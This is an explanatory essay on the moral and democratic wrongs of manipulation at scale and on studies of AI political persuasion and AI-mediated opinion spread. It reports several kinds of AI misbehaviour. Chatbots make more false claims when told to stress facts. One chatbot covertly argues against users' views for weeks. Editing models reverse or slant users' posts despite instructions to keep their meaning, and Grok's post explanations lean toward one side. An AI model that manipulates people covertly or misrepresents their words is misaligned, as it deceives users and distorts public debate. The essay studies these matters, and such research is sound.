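# Societal and democratic wrongs of manipulation at scale

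## What manipulation at scale is and why it raises a separate question

Manipulation at scale is manipulative influence that one campaign, system or design applies across a whole population. It poses a puzzle for moral and democratic theory because an influence can be trivial in each person's life and still determine what a society decides. Suppose a manipulative message reaches ten million voters and gets 50,000 of them, or one in two hundred, to switch from one candidate to her rival. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the gap between the candidates moves by 100,000 votes, or one percentage point. The first candidate then loses if she would otherwise have won by less than that.

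Yet it is hard to find anyone on the receiving end with much to complain about. For 199 people in every 200 the message did nothing. The remaining person cast one vote differently, out of ten million, and her life may go no worse for it. Perhaps tiny complaints add up to a large one. Perhaps the complaint belongs to somebody other than the individual voters, or the result is regrettable without being a wrong to anyone. (The figure of one in two hundred is only an illustration; how far real messages move people, including conversations with AI systems, is a matter for measurement.)

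### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving them reasons or evidence they can inspect and reject. A candidate persuades voters when she publishes the costs of her transport plan next to those of her opponent's and invites them to check the sums. Deception gives people a false belief. *On the concept of political manipulation* (Whitfield, 2022) begins with several cases, including a round of phone calls falsely telling minority voters that polling places have closed.

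Manipulation is influence that exploits flaws in a person's reasoning, or that is indifferent to whether it gives the person any reasons. The standard American example is Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" advertisement from his 1964 presidential race against Barry Goldwater. A small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb goes off, and a voiceover insinuates that Goldwater would probably start a nuclear war. Noggle (2021) points out in *Manipulation in Politics* that it is hard to see anything deceptive in this appeal to fear, yet people still treat the advertisement as a model case of political manipulation.

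Writers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The political theorist Robert Goodin made deception part of the definition, while others treat lying as just one way of planting something faulty in a person's mind, alongside misplaced guilt or attention fixed on the wrong thing. The "or" in the definition above also covers a dispute. In *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, Christiano argues that it is sufficient for manipulation that the manipulator exploits a flawed process of reasoning, knowing that it works because the other person cannot see the flaw or cannot correct it, and that without the flaw that person would have gone against the manipulator's purpose. The philosopher Michael Klenk thinks it is enough to influence someone while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons to them. Christiano objects to a similar view, on which the manipulator is indifferent to reasons,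 because some people manipulate with regret: they would have preferred to give reasons but did not expect reasons to work. That seems right about people, but Klenk's version has the advantage that it can cover a system that simply keeps whatever wording gets a response.

Gerrymandering, or redrawing electoral districts for advantage, is also called manipulation, but it changes the result without changing anyone's mind. Noggle compares such tactics to a trap and psychological manipulation to a trick. The puzzle about the ten million voters concerns psychological manipulation.

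Philosophers disagree about what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) reviews the main explanations: manipulation does harm, it damages the target's autonomy, and it treats a person as a device to operate instead of an agent to reason with. Some writers reject the search for such an explanation. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right, and Shlomo Cohen denies that it is even typically bad. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives both Kantians and welfarists reasons to condemn it. Kantians can object that it fails to respect people's agency, and welfarists that it replaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders who probably know less.

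We can discuss manipulation at scale without first settling what makes manipulation wrong, but the answer affects how the wrong grows with the number of people targeted. If the wrong lies in the harm done, a message that sways one voter in two hundred does very little per person. If it lies in treating people like levers to be pulled, a campaign that targets ten million people has treated all of them that way, and it matters less that most weren't swayed.

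### Why liberal thought said so little

People have worried about the manipulation of crowds since ancient times. Noggle recalls Herodotus's story of Aristagoras, who failed to talk the king of Sparta into a war against Persia and then succeeded with the Athenians. Herodotus concluded that a group is easier to deceive than one man. Ancient critics of democracy saw this mostly as a practical problem, because manipulated assemblies start foolish wars and hand power to tyrants.

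Modern liberals built their theories around coercion. Whitfield traces this pattern to Locke and Mill, whose successors developed principles of non-interference to explain what is wrong with forcing people to act on somebody else's idea of how to live. On these accounts, the state owes its citizens a justification for a policy because the policy coerces them. Whitfield gives two examples in which nobody is forced. A lobbying group prints its leaflets to look like utility bills so that people will open them, and a legislator breaks up an alliance between two colleagues because each will then need him as a partner. Both are plainly exercises of power for political ends, but a theory that asks for justification only where there is force does not cover them.

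In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware called manipulation central to democratic theory and one of the least studied concepts related to power and control. Forty years later, the remark still seemed true to Noggle, despite a great deal of work in between.

Much of that work also focuses on one person manipulating another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's running example, Irving tries to get Tonya to do what he wants through tactics such as guilt trips and nagging. Whitfield does separate the manipulation of individuals from the manipulation of committees, institutions and states. An electorate does not fit neatly into either category, because it is not one mind and, outside the act of voting, has no chair or agenda through which it could arrive at a view.

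Democracies still have more at stake than other systems, because their legitimacy, meaning their right to rule, rests on the consent and choices of citizens. Noggle writes that if governing elites manipulate the public, a government may be shaping the opinion it claims to respond to. He cites the philosopher Assaf Sharon for the strongest version of this worry, which is that manipulated voters' judgments "express no independent will", a worse problem than bad judgment.

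### Harms and wrongs

A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong breaches what is owed to them. Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, relies on this difference when he sets out the liberal view of criminal law, on which the state may punish only harms that are also wrongs, meaning harms that people did not consent to and that nothing justifies or excuses.

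Harm and wrong can each occur without the other. A senator who loses her seat because her opponent had the better argument suffers a real setback but has no grievance. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, borrows an example of a harmless wrong from Arthur Ripstein. An intruder uses keys to enter your home without damaging the lock, naps in your bed in lint-free pajamas, and leaves everything clean. He has not harmed you, but almost everyone agrees that he has wronged you.

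To explain such cases, Healey keeps the link between wrongs and interests but makes it indirect. People have interests in privacy and in control over their homes, so they could reasonably reject a rule that let strangers use their beds. They may therefore legitimately expect strangers to stay out. The intruder breaches that expectation whether or not the intrusion harms anyone's interests.

A voter who watched the Daisy advertisement and was unmoved may be in the same position as the owner of the bed. That depends on whether citizens are entitled to expect campaigns not to try to influence them in that way, and showing that her vote stayed the same does not settle the question. Evidence about the size of an effect bears directly on whether people were harmed, but much less directly on whether they were wronged.

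Views also differ on how strong the moral objection to manipulation is. In the encyclopedia's test case, an interrogator can manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where in a city she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, he would have to let the bomb go off, which few people accept. A weaker view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*: it always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view the interrogator acts rightly, though it would have been better to get the answer honestly if he could. A still weaker view holds only that there is a presumption against manipulation. When the presumption fails, as it does for misdirection in sport, the manipulation is not wrong even *pro tanto*.

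Scale can increase both the wrong manipulation does and the good it achieves. A public health campaign that frightens ten million people by dubious means may wrong each of them slightly and also save many lives. On the *pro tanto* view, saving those lives could justify the campaign, but the dubious means would still count against it, and the health ministry would still have had reason to look for honest ones.

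### Four claims about manipulating the public

People who say that someone has manipulated the public may mean any of four things, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

They may mean that the campaign wrongs many individuals one by one, repeating the wrong Irving does to Tonya. Christiano describes how this works in politics. Manipulators aim impersonally at a large number of people and succeed with only a fraction, but the effort is worthwhile to them if they influence enough people. Influence that is unlikely to change any given person but has a predictable effect on the group is known as stochastic manipulation. The claim requires no new moral ideas. Its weakness, as the puzzle showed, is that each wrong looks so small.

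They may mean that the campaign wrongs individuals *as citizens*, as Christiano argues. Most people have little time, money or energy to spend on politics and must decide on thin information. Others have the means to target messages at narrow groups, and enough sophistication to resist such messages themselves. When a society divides systematically into people who manipulate and people who are successfully manipulated, the division favours the manipulators' interests at the expense of everyone they manipulate, which is a failure of political equality. Individuals still hold the complaint, because they were supposed to have an equal say. So it arguably extends to a voter who never received the message, if other people's manipulated votes decided something on which she was owed an equal say. Christiano excludes people who had every opportunity to avoid manipulation but let themselves get carried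 away. They may damage public debate, but they are not victims of inequality.

A bolder claim is that the campaign wrongs the public itself. In *Social Media, Emergent Manipulation, and Political Legitimacy*, Pham, Rubel and Castro discuss Cambridge Analytica, a firm that used psychological profiles to target political advertising, and the Internet Research Agency, which ran disinformation campaigns on social media. They argue that the moral concerns about both cannot be reduced to effects on individuals. The "emergent manipulation" in their title exists at the level of a group. Concluding that the public is wronged requires the further premise that a people can be owed something. Noggle quotes James Fishkin, a theorist of deliberative democracy, as objecting to manipulation because its purpose is to distort the public will. Taken literally, this objection requires an account of what the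 public will is.

Last, something valuable may suffer even though nobody has wronged anybody. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that an environment full of advertising tilts people's preferences towards private consumption and away from public goods. No single advertisement has this effect, and every advertiser could have kept to the rules. Feinberg uses the term "free-floating evils" for evils that wrong no one in particular and so give no one a grievance, and offers the defaming of the long dead as a possible example. The fit is loose, since defaming the dead may leave every living person's interests intact, while a degraded public debate sets back the interests of nearly everyone. His conclusion about law still applies to some extent. On the liberal view he defends, the criminal law should not intervene where nobody has a grievance, so a critic who can establish only this kind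 of damage will have to argue for some other remedy.

### Who is behind the influence

A domestic campaigner is a member of the public she addresses and is entitled to compete for its votes, so any objection must be to her methods. It can still be hard to say who did the manipulating. Many theories define manipulation by what the manipulator believes about the reasons being offered, and Noggle notes that a single campaign advertisement may be the work of dozens of people with different beliefs.

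A foreign state has no vote in the election it tries to influence. The usual example of foreign influence is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". Some people would object to such an operation even if every message were true, which suggests that they object to who is speaking as well as how.

A company that sets the behaviour of a widely used product could influence its users' politics without intending to. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned that if citizens get their political information from language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, even weak biases in the answers could shift the distribution of beliefs among users. They put the combined user base at over 100 million people a month, and it has since grown much larger. Developers cannot easily stay neutral, because someone has to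 decide when the model should take a side and when it should set out competing views. Models that refused to take sides on the war in Ukraine drew complaints of false equivalence between aggressor and victim.

In some cases, no particular person is behind the influence. For example, software might try out content, notifications and layouts on a platform's users and keep whatever raises some target behaviour, such as time spent or votes for a candidate. The encyclopedia uses this example to show why it is difficult to require intent for manipulation. The software may settle on tactics that anyone would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. One could drop the requirement of intent, keep it and deny that this is manipulation, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or blame the designers for taking too little care. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*,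 observe that the victim of a human manipulator typically knows whom to be angry with, while online it is unclear whether asking "who" makes sense, and people react with confusion or fatigue. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, argue that the familiar objections to AI-driven targeting, including manipulation, have more force against the structure as a whole than against one party's dealings with another. If they are right, the objection still holds when there is no culprit, but it is mainly about the structure.

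## How far AI conversations move political opinions

Most evidence about AI and political opinion comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers pay people to rate their agreement with a political statement, have them chat with a language model instructed to argue for it, and then ask them to rate it again. The effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no such chat. By this measure, AI systems now persuade people better than professional campaigners do. But in the one long experiment that resembled ordinary chatbot use, most of the effect disappeared.

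### The British issue experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position on a scale from 0 to 100. People who initially disagreed with that position moved 15.2 points.

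An average shift of 9.4 points could mean that everyone softened slightly, or that a few people moved a long way while the rest stayed put. It is not the percentage of people who changed sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, compares a shift of about this size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and coming out lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

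In the British study, some participants read a 200-word message from a model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved opinions 41% more than the message with one model and 52% more with another. But in two American studies, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*). Conversation's advantage in the British study was only about three points, which a smaller study could easily miss.

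Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage in customised messages, although many people since Cambridge Analytica have feared messages that fit each voter's psychology. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring. They gave models each person's starting opinion and their explanation of it, and trained some models on details such as age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

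Facts helped much more. The researchers compared eight sets of instructions, including ones that told the model to use stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The most persuasive set told it to supply facts and evidence, and moved people's opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

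When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. Overall, 81% of their claims were accurate, but the accuracy of one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since conditions with more of them were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

### Choosing between real candidates

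Opinions about a policy may be easier to move than votes. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI conversations could move votes during the 2024 US presidential campaign and the 2025 national campaigns in Canada and Poland. The US part had 2,306 participants, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and knew that it would try to persuade them.

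*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes of conversation with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 0-to-100 preference scale. Most of these voters will still have preferred Trump.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Here the comparison group had talked to a chatbot arguing for the rival candidate, so the gap between the groups combines the effects of both chatbots. In the US, people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than people who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the equivalent gap for Trump was 2.2 points. Compared with people's own earlier answers, the shifts were smaller, at 2.1 points toward Harris and 1.4 toward Trump.

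The gaps were wider in Canada, at 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, at 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. Perhaps Americans already had firmer views of their two candidates. Facts mattered here too. In Canada, the pro-Poilievre chatbot's before-and-after gain dropped from 7.2 points to 2.5 when it had to argue without them.

The American chatbots also made people who already supported the candidate being promoted slightly more likely to say they would vote. A campaign could therefore gain without changing anyone's mind about the candidates. All of these are stated intentions that nobody checked against ballots.

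### AI against expert persuaders

A ten-point shift is hard to judge without knowing how far a skilled person could move opinions in the same kind of text chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured opinions about British policy issues. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

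Among the human persuaders, the debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuader | Shift compared with a neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
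|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used more facts, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish the change from chance.

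The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Under these limits, its lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to lie in how much it can say in a short time. This fits the earlier finding about facts and makes an unusual insight into human weakness a less likely explanation.

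The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a canvasser whose firm had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change behaviour as well as ratings on a scale, though giving away part of a small bonus is very different from changing one's vote.

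### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In all of these experiments, people discussed politics with an AI because they were paid to. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to daily life. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

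The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's opinions are, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted them by 0.034. If opinions follow a bell curve, the conversation would move someone in the middle past about 14 of every 100 people, and the hidden persuasion would move them past about one. On a two-answer question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 21 percentage points for the conversation and 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion.

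The smaller figure, 0.034, is imprecise. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two such groups has a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would make the estimate somewhat more precise, but an experiment of this size can still hardly distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero or from an effect twice as large. It can, however, rule out an effect anywhere near 0.36.

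Other experiments suggest that hiding a chatbot's purpose makes it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covers 60 British policy positions on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, and reports that disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning before the chat gave some protection. A likelier explanation for Kalla's result than the concealment itself is that his hidden persuader had few chances to argue. It had to wait for an economic policy to come up among everything else people ask chatbots about, and presumably could not argue at length without giving itself away. The open conversation was entirely about economic policy, and it came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

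A political conversation with an AI can move opinion even when the AI has no instructions to take a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports on spoken conversations about an issue, with opinions rated on a scale from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Compared with a control group, an AI that pushed towards "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points in that direction, and one that pushed towards "too far" moved them 0.38 points. An AI with no instructions to take a side moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". If that result holds more widely, people who choose to discuss politics with an assistant may find their opinions shifting somewhat without anyone having planned it.

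### Why the laboratory overstates the effect

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen et al., 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing political persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message and then accept it. The survey experiments measure only the second step, because everyone in them receives the message. Outside the experiments, campaigns have to pay to reach people. Including that cost, Chen and colleagues estimate from simulations that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. Campaigns could therefore already get the same result without chatbots for, at most, about twice the price. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots probably do not yet pose a substantial threat to democracies, because it is hard to get enough people to talk to them, but that the risk will grow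 as more people use them.

Simon expects several bottlenecks to limit what these systems can do. He argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. The 2026 American midterm elections gave some idea of how hard it is to get attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used AI chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

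A low response rate sharply limits how many votes a chatbot campaign can gain. Suppose a campaign texts a million voters and 17,000 reply. If each of them moved as much as the American participants in the *Nature* study, whose chance of choosing the chatbot's candidate rose by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points, the campaign would gain roughly 240 to 360 votes. That could decide a very close local race, but the same effect would yield 14,000 to 21,000 votes if all million voters took part.

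People who reply, or who sign up for experiments, may also be easier to persuade than those who do not. Tadepalli suggests that someone willing to spend time debating an issue for a study probably does not hold a very strong view on it. He adds that participants trust the AI as a source by default, whereas people are suspicious of a canvasser at their door.

Another problem for a campaign is that the effect fades. In the British issue experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, which is a lot for one short conversation. In the later contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a median of ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new decision about giving to charity after about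 four and a half months. So a conversation the week before an election could matter much more than the same conversation the previous winter, unless someone keeps repeating it.

Participants in these studies hear one advocate and give their opinion immediately afterwards, before hearing any reply, whereas voters also hear from rival campaigns, newspapers and friends. If both candidates in a race used equally good chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect would cancel out, and any remaining effect would depend on differences between the two sides. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could shift influence to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions their systems will argue for.

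Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the spending had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This is decent evidence against a large effect, but a small one would be hard to detect. Polls miss for many reasons, and a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point gain for Republicans. Most of the spending also went to advertisements with AI-generated footage, whereas the large effects in the experiments came from conversation. Tadepalli's figure on text messages is more relevant, and it suggests that campaigns have not yet found a way to get many people to talk.

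### What a shift in opinion says about manipulation

Most of these experiments measured persuasion. The chatbots openly argued for a position, mainly with facts, and people were free to object or leave. A voter who changes her mind after learning something true about a transport policy may be better off for the conversation. A ten-point shift in opinion therefore does not measure how much manipulation occurred, and it is not enough by itself to show that AI companies or campaigns are manipulating the public.

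Still, the facts may not always have persuaded people by giving them good reasons. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could also hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, as the share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with their sense that their partner had lied. The researchers offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more, which the data cannot separate. Each claim may add something, a longer list may be likelier to contain the one argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A persuader who deliberately relied on this last tendency would be exploiting a flaw in people's reasoning, which is enough for manipulation on Christiano's account.

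Kalla's hidden persuader comes closest here to a test of manipulation, because it concealed what it was doing. Its estimated effect was one percentage point. Even an average effect that small matters at scale, because among ten million users it would mean 100,000 people giving a different answer, not counting anyone they went on to influence.

The figure is hard to apply to a whole electorate for two reasons. The true effect may be zero, for the statistical reasons above. Kalla's chatbot also argued against whatever each participant already believed, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other, which would tend to bring the two groups closer together across a population. To swing a vote, a system would have to push everyone in the same direction, including many people who already agreed with it and whose opinions could shift only a little further.

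## How small shifts in individuals become large shifts in a population

An influence that barely changes individuals can shift a population in two ways. It may push everyone in the same direction, so that the small effects add up instead of cancelling out, or people may pass it on to one another until it grows. The first follows from simple arithmetic, but the second depends on a model of how people influence each other, and the evidence for that model is much weaker.

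### A push in one direction

Suppose a million voters choose between two candidates. Each voter is equally likely to pick either one, and no voter influences another. The first candidate can expect 500,000 votes, and her total will nearly always be close to that because chance votes for her and against her largely cancel out. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far a total strays from its average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × ½ × ½, or 500 votes. In about 95 elections out of 100, her total would fall between 499,000 and 501,000.

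Now suppose something nudges every voter by half a percentage point, so that each picks her with a probability of 50.5%. (The message to ten million voters that switched one in two hundred had an effect of the same size.) Her expected total rises by 5,000 votes, or ten standard deviations, which raises her chance of winning from 50% to nearly 100%.

The nudge matters this much only because the electorate is large. Among 100 voters, it adds an average of half a vote, while the standard deviation is five votes, so the candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 54%. Among 10,000 voters, it adds an average of 50 votes, the standard deviation is also 50, and her chance rises to about 84%. The nudge's effect grows in proportion to the number of voters, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

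Ten standard deviations overstates what a manipulator could achieve, because real votes are not independent. A recession or a scandal moves many voters at once, and such swings do not shrink as the electorate grows. If they caused the candidate's vote share to vary with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a half-point push would be a quarter of a standard deviation and would raise her chance of winning from 50% to about 60%. That is still a large gain from changing one voter in 200. But the push has to favor the same side for everyone, unlike the one from Kalla's hidden chatbot.

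### When a majority errs together

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, used similar arithmetic in 1785 to show when to trust a majority. His jury theorem concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If voters judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a larger group is more likely to choose correctly, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth.

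If each voter is right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about 98%. A million such voters will cast about 510,000 correct votes, which is twenty standard deviations above half. If each voter is right only 49% of the time, the majority of a million voters is almost surely wrong. Moving one voter in fifty from the right answer to the wrong one can therefore change a large majority from almost always right to almost always wrong.

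Voters who have read the same misleading report will tend to make the same mistake, even if they vote in secret and never speak to each other, so their votes are not independent in the sense Condorcet's theorem requires. The encyclopedia sets out a later version of the theorem that allows for this, in which a very large group is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. If that evidence is misleading in 30% of decisions, even an enormous electorate gets only the other 70% right.

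An AI system that most voters consult would be a shared source of this kind, and a little reliance on it would be enough to produce a shared mistake. In one of the encyclopedia's models, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only if she judges alone and judges correctly. If voters are right 51% of the time by themselves, the majority will then probably go wrong once more than about 2% of them copy the leader. If they are right 60% of the time, the threshold is about 17%. Copying helps when the leader is right, so a reliable source could improve most of a group's decisions while making the source's occasional errors very hard to outvote.

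Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and elections are partly about what people want. The example of the million voters doesn't depend on there being a correct answer.

### How opinions spread through a network

So far each voter has received the push and kept it to herself. To describe what happens when people also influence each other, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, built a model that researchers still use widely. In the version that matters here, each person has an innate opinion, a number from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In every round she averages it with what her contacts currently think:

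new opinion = λ × innate opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion of her contacts

The average gives more weight to contacts who influence her more. Her stubbornness is λ, which is between 0 and 1. (Some papers, including *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), use λ for the reverse, susceptibility to influence.) Because nobody in the model fully abandons her innate opinion, people can influence each other indefinitely and still disagree.

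Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, put an AI system between these people. A contact's opinion now passes through the AI before anyone else sees it, as happens when someone asks a platform to improve a post. In the simplest version, the AI changes opinions like this:

perceived opinion = m × actual opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and m is its fidelity. An AI with m = 1 would pass on every opinion intact, and one with m = 0 would turn every post into a statement of ν. Mathematically, the AI acts like an extra, invisible contact whom everyone shares and who always holds opinion ν.

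Suppose opinion averages 0.5, the neutral point is 0.8 and the fidelity is 0.9. The AI turns posts that average 0.5 into posts that average 0.53, a one-off bias of 0.03. If λ is 0.3, readers give these posts a weight of 0.7, and the average opinion rises by 0.021 after one round. People then write their next posts from this slightly higher starting point, and the AI edits those too. Each round adds 0.63 times as much as the round before (the readers' weight of 0.7 times the AI's fidelity of 0.9). The additions of 0.021, 0.013, 0.008 and so on total about 0.057, nearly twice the original bias.

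In general, the final shift in average opinion is the one-off bias multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

This formula assumes that everyone is equally stubborn, that the AI edits everyone's posts, and that everyone exerts the same total influence on others, which rules out celebrities. The result depends heavily on stubbornness. The following figures show this for an AI with a fidelity of 0.9 and a one-off bias of 0.03.

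| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift in average opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.142 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.012 |

The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, where m is the AI's fidelity and λ is people's stubbornness. At this fidelity, that means a stubbornness below about 0.47. Above that, people's attachment to their own opinions reduces the bias. As stubbornness approaches zero, the average opinion moves to the AI's neutral point unless the AI is perfectly faithful.

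### The slant in edited posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether real models have such a bias by having nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, starting from text that people had written. They instructed the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. Automatic classifiers then scored each text from 0 to 1 for how far it supported or opposed the topic.

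All the models introduced slants, mostly in similar directions. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, shifted Twitter posts in favour of five of the six topics they covered and against the sixth, atheism. The five included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so the slant cannot be simply left-wing or right-wing. Part of it may come from a tendency towards upbeat wording, which would make complaints about almost any topic read more like praise.

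Sometimes the edit reversed the post's position. It turned a sarcastic message to the United Nations, with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, into a call for climate action. Gemma turned 61% of the posts against feminism into ones the classifiers labelled favourable, but turned fewer than 1% of the favourable posts into unfavourable ones. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model in the test, the figures were 19% and 1%. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main estimates, reasoning that few people would publish a post that contradicted their own views.

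A model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of how it slants its edits. The two were only moderately correlated (r = 0.41), and on atheism the models tended to express a favourable view when asked directly but edit other people's posts against it.

The researchers used the slants they had measured in Gemma in simulations on real social networks, mainly one of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million connections. The simulations dropped the formula's simplifying assumptions. In a typical run, the AI edited the posts of 60% of users for 100 rounds. On abortion, average opinion always moved in the direction of Gemma's slant, and it moved furthest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

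That figure is the largest from a range of settings, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. In the simple formula, an AI can produce amplification of 8.9 only if stubbornness is about 0.1 or lower. A ratio can also be large because the one-off bias was tiny, in which case the resulting shift is still small.

### Grok's explanations on X

An AI system can also mediate communication between people when it explains a post to its readers. X has an "Explain this post" button that prompts Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to give three short points of context. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this feature on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, using X's published instructions. They generated five explanations of each post and used another language model to classify the resulting 1,170 claims.

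When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims were supportive and 4% were opposed. After adjustment for repeated measurements of the same posts, Grok backed pro-life posts an estimated 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice ones (95% interval, 9 to 38 points).

Tsirtsis and colleagues then removed each of X's four guidelines for Grok in turn. Most of the slant came from the instruction to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. Including it added about 20 points to the gap in support, and without it there was no statistically significant slant. The instruction does not mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have intended this result. A platform that wanted such a result could get it by changing a sentence, and the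 researchers doubt that EU law would prevent this.

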